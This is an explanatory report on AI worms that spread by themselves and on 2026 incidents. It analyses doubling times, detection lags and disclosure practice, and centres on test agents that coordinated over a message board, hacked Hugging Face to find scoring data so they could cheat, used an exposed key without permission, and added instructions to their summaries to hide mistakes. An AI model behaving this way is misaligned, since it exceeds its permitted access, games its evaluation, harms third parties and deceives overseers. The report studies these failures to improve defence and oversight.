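In each of 15 trials, the worm ran for seven days without human help on a network of 33 machines. On average, it correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator privileges on 23.1 (70 percent of the network) and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper also gives 73.8 percent as the share of the network the worm broke into, but that is the share of the machines whose weakness it had identified.

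Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to gain administrator privileges succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code the model wrote. The worm spread anyway because its copies kept trying. If a machine withstood one copy, another could still attack it, perhaps with a different method.

The AI worm grew from one copy to 20.4 in seven days, which is 4.35 doublings, or roughly one every 1.6 days. Slammer's published doubling time was 8.5 seconds, so the AI worm was about 16,000 times slower. Its pace was closer to that of COVID-19 in Europe in early 2020, when cases doubled about every three days.

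The estimated doubling time of 1.6 days needs a good deal of caution. A single copy can double only five times in a network of 33 machines, so the worm was running out of targets for much of the week. Guan and colleagues also describe its early growth as linear, not exponential. It reached half the network in about five days, or 3.3 machines a day. At that rate, going from one copy to two takes about seven hours, but going from eight to 16 takes two and a half days, so no single doubling time describes the whole week.

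Mandiant's median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. In that time, a worm that doubled every 1.6 days would grow from one machine to about 400, while one that added 3.3 machines a day would reach fewer than 50. An experiment on a network of several thousand machines could show which growth pattern is closer to the truth, but 33 machines are too few.

Conditions in the laboratory also favoured the worm. All the machines could reach each other, none ran security software, and every one had at least one weakness. The researchers didn't have enough processors to equip each trial separately, so they provided a pool that the copies shared. They acknowledge that this may have made the worm faster than it would be in practice. In a separate test, the worm installed its own language model on a new machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

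*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first known as ClawWorm, measured how reliably a malicious message passes from one AI agent to the next. In 2,250 trials on agents using five language models, 63 percent of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 percent for the most resistant model to 84 percent for the most compliant. The paper also tested chains of up to five steps, apparently using only the most compliant model. Depending on how the message travelled, 74 to 96 percent of steps succeeded, and the average chain lasted 3.0 to 4.8 steps.

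The reproduction number is the success rate per step multiplied by the number of new agents each infected agent contacts. At 40 percent success, an infected agent has to reach more than 2.5 susceptible agents on average for the message to keep spreading. At 84 percent, about 1.2 are enough. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts in each round, which gives reproduction numbers between 2 and 4.2, and they project that the message would reach most of a population of 40,000 agents. That projection depends on the assumed number of contacts, and it measures time in rounds of interaction instead of hours, so calculating a doubling time would require knowing how often real agents exchange messages.

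### Size, hardware and visibility

Many security specialists doubt that AI systems will spread like worms any time soon. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gives their reasons and describes a separate experiment by Palisade Research. In the experiment, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable systems and installed copies of a language model. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them the tools. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent with Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent with OpenAI's.

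The sceptics first point to size. The model file in that experiment was about 119 gigabytes, almost 300 million times the size of Slammer, which was 404 bytes. The next table shows how long it takes to copy several models over an uninterrupted connection of one gigabit a second. The sizes of the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026).

| What is copied | Size | Time at one gigabit a second |
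|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 865 gigabytes | 1.9 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 160 gigabytes | 21 minutes |
| Model in Palisade's experiment | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes |
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 3 millionths of a second |

Large models also need hardware that most computers lack. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted by Live Science, thinks it is currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself across a network. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's systems would probably attract attention if anyone was monitoring them.

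Guan and colleagues largely avoided the problems of size and hardware. Their worm used a 2025 model that fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and most copies of the worm didn't carry the model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable processor. Copies on the others sent their prompts to a machine that could run the model, so a cheap household device could be used in the attack.

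The worm took days to spread, mostly because each target required hundreds of requests to the language model. Transfer time mattered much less, since an 80-gigabyte file takes about 11 minutes to copy at one gigabit a second. Faster processors and more efficient models are both likely, and they would speed up such a worm.

The stronger argument is that defenders could detect the worm. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls it at best a laboratory demonstration among easy targets. He thinks even basic monitoring could have flagged some of its behaviour, such as network scanning and repeated break-in attempts. The researchers agree that it left consistent traces. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that a criminal could direct the same model to conceal its activity.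 The experiment didn't test how well a model of this size could do that while also breaking into machines.

The worm's copies share a few processors, so if a company disconnects every machine that runs the language model, the remaining copies can't decide what to do next. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to send its requests to another machine when one fails, so disconnecting only some of them wouldn't be enough. Some might also be outside the company. But a network usually has far fewer of these machines than ordinary computers, so they are a sensible place to start looking.

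### Comparing AI systems with worms, viruses and species

Identical copies of a database program or a language model share the same faults. Every ChatGPT user with the new GPT-4o got the same overly flattering model, and a trick that works on one copy of Kimi K3 will probably work on the others. An attacker's copies also share weaknesses. Guan and colleagues' agents all used one model, and all were worse at breaking into websites than at attacking ordinary Linux services. But language models choose their words partly at random, so identical copies don't always do the same thing, and the worm's persistence depended on this variation.

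Installing one patch everywhere would have stopped Slammer, but it would not stop this worm. An adaptive worm can infect any machine with a weakness that its model can find and use. Those weaknesses can include flaws that became public after the model was trained. Three of the test machines had such flaws, all made public in 2026, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts when given public information about them.

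Each repaired weakness removes some targets and so slows the worm. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity quoted by Live Science, concludes that nobody can patch their way out of such an attack, which goes too far if it means that patching is useless. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, recommends the familiar measures of patching promptly, using strong passwords and requiring a second check at login. Dividing a network into sections should help too, since the worm had the advantage of an undivided network.

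An adaptive worm may also get past a general block, because its copies need not send similar traffic. Defenders would then have to isolate infected machines one by one, each within about 1.44 times the worm's doubling time. For a worm that doubles every 1.6 days, the limit is about 2.3 days, which is slow enough for people to respond. Sophos found that intruders went undetected for a median of two days at customers it was already monitoring, so a well-monitored company might just meet the limit, but most others probably wouldn't. If such worms spread ten times faster, the limit would fall to five or six hours.

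The comparison with viruses is weaker for recovery. Many people who recover from an infection are protected for a while, which helps end an epidemic. A cleaned computer is as vulnerable as before unless someone also repairs the weakness, and Guan and colleagues designed surviving copies to be able to reinfect it.

Published weights are more like the seeds of an invasive plant. A copy on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and nobody can search every disk. It may also become more harmful long after its release, just as the foreign fig trees in Florida began to spread only when their pollinating wasps arrived. Earlier evaluations had judged small open-weight models too weak to be much of a threat as worms. Guan and colleagues left their 2025 model unchanged and wrote a better program around it, which broke the task into steps and supplied the information the model lacked. A company that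 tests a model before publishing it can therefore measure what the model does with the tools available then, but copies will still exist when someone writes better tools.

Unlike a virus or a mussel, a hosted model can be switched off. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day without users having to do anything, and it had an earlier version they could use instead. If there were no such version, switching a model off would interrupt the work of everyone who depends on it, so a company might hesitate for the same reasons as an official considering a lockdown.

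The switch could even work against some worms. Guan and colleagues chose a model that ran on the infected machines, so no company could turn it off. They note that a future worm could use stolen access keys to reach more powerful commercial models, and so would not need to carry a large file or find special hardware. But the company running the model could then cancel the keys, if it could tell the worm's requests from those of ordinary customers.

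## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and stopped

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment. But the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI didn't connect it to the agents until 20 July.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI was running the test internally on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they hoped data held by Hugging Face would reveal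 how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But the agreed scope of their review did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the times given for the company's response come from OpenAI itself.

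### From intrusion to disclosure

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The times of the administrator access and the last action come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the victim's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to the agents | 0 |
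| 11 July, 22:43 | The agents gain administrator access to several internal systems | 18 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm at OpenAI reports unusual account activity | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test | 8 days 13 hours |
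| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and informs Hugging Face | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | 10 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gives no hour. This suggests detection on Monday 13 July, about two days after the intrusion began. That was much faster than the median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations, but the agents took only 18 hours to gain administrator access.

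The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, which probably delayed the response. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone on duty within minutes, any day of the week. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody had combined them or given them enough priority.

A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face identify the intrusion. When staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines, and Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also mattered for recovery, because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the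 stolen secrets, according to noze. A company relying on that search could have left most of them unchanged.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It was asking as a customer and didn't yet suspect its own agents. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. Both dates could be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

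By 20 July Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI's discovery did not shorten the attack, though it helped establish who was responsible. OpenAI then published its statement within a day. A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference, because most of them start at discovery.

### Alarms before the intrusion

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

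Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and made it unavailable. An alarm went off on 5 July, and staff found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

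The alarm on 27 June led staff to the right test, but they decided to let it continue. That may have seemed reasonable, because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so staff would expect some alarms. But a precautionary pause would have caused little disruption. It would have delayed some results without interrupting any customer's service, and it would have given staff time to find out what else the agents were doing.

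Information also didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered. An internal team had seen such communication about forty days earlier. Under the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks, the team's observation would count as detection, and the responsible authority should hear about it within a day.

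Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Even on 19 July, the first steps to stop the test came five and a half hours after the alarm. Less than three hours after the alarm, agents were reading some of the 956 passwords, keys and other secrets they obtained from OpenAI's cloud systems. After about four hours, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. They also created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version.

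How long OpenAI took to recognise the problem depends on which event is treated as its start. The next table shows the number of days from each event to 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the intrusion.

| Possible start, 2026 | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first known unexpected file on a shared server | 20 April | 91 |
| An agent leaves the first message for others | 12 May | 69 |
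| Agents reach the internet through the shared server | 26 May | 55 |
| Agents gain administrator access to the server | 26 June | 24 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 9 |

For the harm to Hugging Face, the right lag to use is nine days. The longer lags measure how long OpenAI had to prevent it. Counting all 91 days as a failure would be harsh, since a single stray file in April gave little reason to expect an attack in July. But by 26 June the agents had much more serious access, and OpenAI received an alarm the next day.

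### Whether the harm multiplied

Participation in the attack spread from agent to agent, but the agents couldn't create more of themselves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for the test. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 had joined the message board within hours of its first message on 8 July. Growth from one agent to 50 is between five and six doublings. The board then took days to reach about 1,200 participants, which is fewer than five further doublings.

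Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. Agents learned about the attack by reading the messages there, and often took up part of the work. These messages resembled the malicious ones in Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm experiments, although a single post could reach every agent that visited the board. OpenAI itself had started the agents susceptible to this, and it added to their number when it launched more batches on 10 and 11 July.

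Each agent also had a limited budget and stopped when its run ended. By the morning of 12 July many runs were over, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Some agents had found little that would help them cheat. The attack was slowing before Hugging Face cut it off. Daily counts from noze work out at about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, 160 on 12 July and 80 on 13 July up to the last recorded action.

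Waiting would still have been risky for the company, because an intruder who already has access can do serious damage with few actions. The agents downloaded source code from Hugging Face in the early hours of 13 July, when their activity was lower.

Some of the harm continued after the runs ended. The agents left working access on OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July agents using a different unreleased model found and used it. The keys stolen by the npm worm posed the same problem. At Hugging Face, the agents had also set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. But the language models directing the attack ran at OpenAI, so stopping them there would have left those programs without new instructions.

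The attack consisted mostly of many parallel runs that shared information. The doubling formula describes the first hours of recruitment better than the whole attack. If the agents had been able to start new agents outside OpenAI, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on its test network, the end of the test wouldn't have limited the number of attackers.

### Incidents found or disclosed later

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and published a notice before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Other incidents had no victim with such a team. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

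The discovery dates for four of these cases come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Hugging Face intrusion is included for comparison.

| Incident | OpenAI discovered it, 2026 | OpenAI published it, 2026 | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
| A model inserts unrelated instructions into summaries of its work | 9 August | 16 September | 38 |
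| Models add instructions to their summaries to hide mistakes | 9 July | 16 September | 69 |
| A model uses an exposed access key without permission | 25 May | 16 September | 114 |
| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | 25 May | 16 September | 114 |

The last case probably went unnoticed for about seven months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what appears to be the same incident and dates it to October 2025. At least two of the cases were discovered on the same day, 25 May, which suggests that they were found together in a review of old records. None of these four did damage comparable to the Hugging Face intrusion, so publishing them was less urgent.

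In September, an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found another early warning, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the company's servers for weaknesses as early as 13 May. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that the agents had broken in during this attempt. OpenAI's August report had mentioned the use of one account's credentials that day, but the researchers thought the activity went further.

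Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the larger intrusion. This is possible, and Hugging Face would certainly have had more reason to watch for them. But OpenAI let the tests continue after alarms on 27 June and 5 July, so an alarm in May might not have been enough.

In a separate case that spring, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks before the case became public. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* gives OpenAI's explanation that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A dormant site is unlikely to have anyone watching it, so a developer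 can't rely on the victim to report the problem.

Other AI companies besides OpenAI have also disclosed incidents late. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The Indian Express reported that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

Such comparisons include only disclosed incidents. A company that searches its old records carefully may find incidents that went unnoticed for a long time, and so appear slower than a company that never looks. OpenAI cautions that its six reports don't show how common such behaviour is, and the same caution applies to estimating a typical delay from them.

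### New targets and procedures

OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Any employee can report a possible incident, and investigators decide whether the company should disclose it.

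These targets would make publication much faster if OpenAI meets them. The most recently discovered case in the table took about 27 business days to be published, more than twice the longer target. But an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as complex, so the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about quickly may have no deadline. A disclosure target also doesn't limit how long someone can take to end a dangerous test, and publication can come long after the developer has stopped the harm or before it has.

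OpenAI's response plans address that problem more directly. The company intends to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It also plans to set thresholds for immediate containment during training. Its description of the escalation process gives no time limits for these decisions, but deciding beforehand who has that authority would remove one source of delay.

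OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. After the incident, it ran the review system it uses for its public products on records of the agents' actions and found that the system would have flagged many of them. The system hadn't been active during the test. Because OpenAI already understood the incident it was checking, the result doesn't establish how many false alarms the system would produce across all of the company's tests. The June alarm also shows that a correct warning may not be enough, because a person, or a program the company has authorised, still has to stop the test.

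On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary practices that define a control incident. Some of the agents' activity in May fits that definition. If OpenAI had used it in June, staff investigating the alarm would have had less reason to treat the agents' behaviour as an ordinary part of a hacking test.
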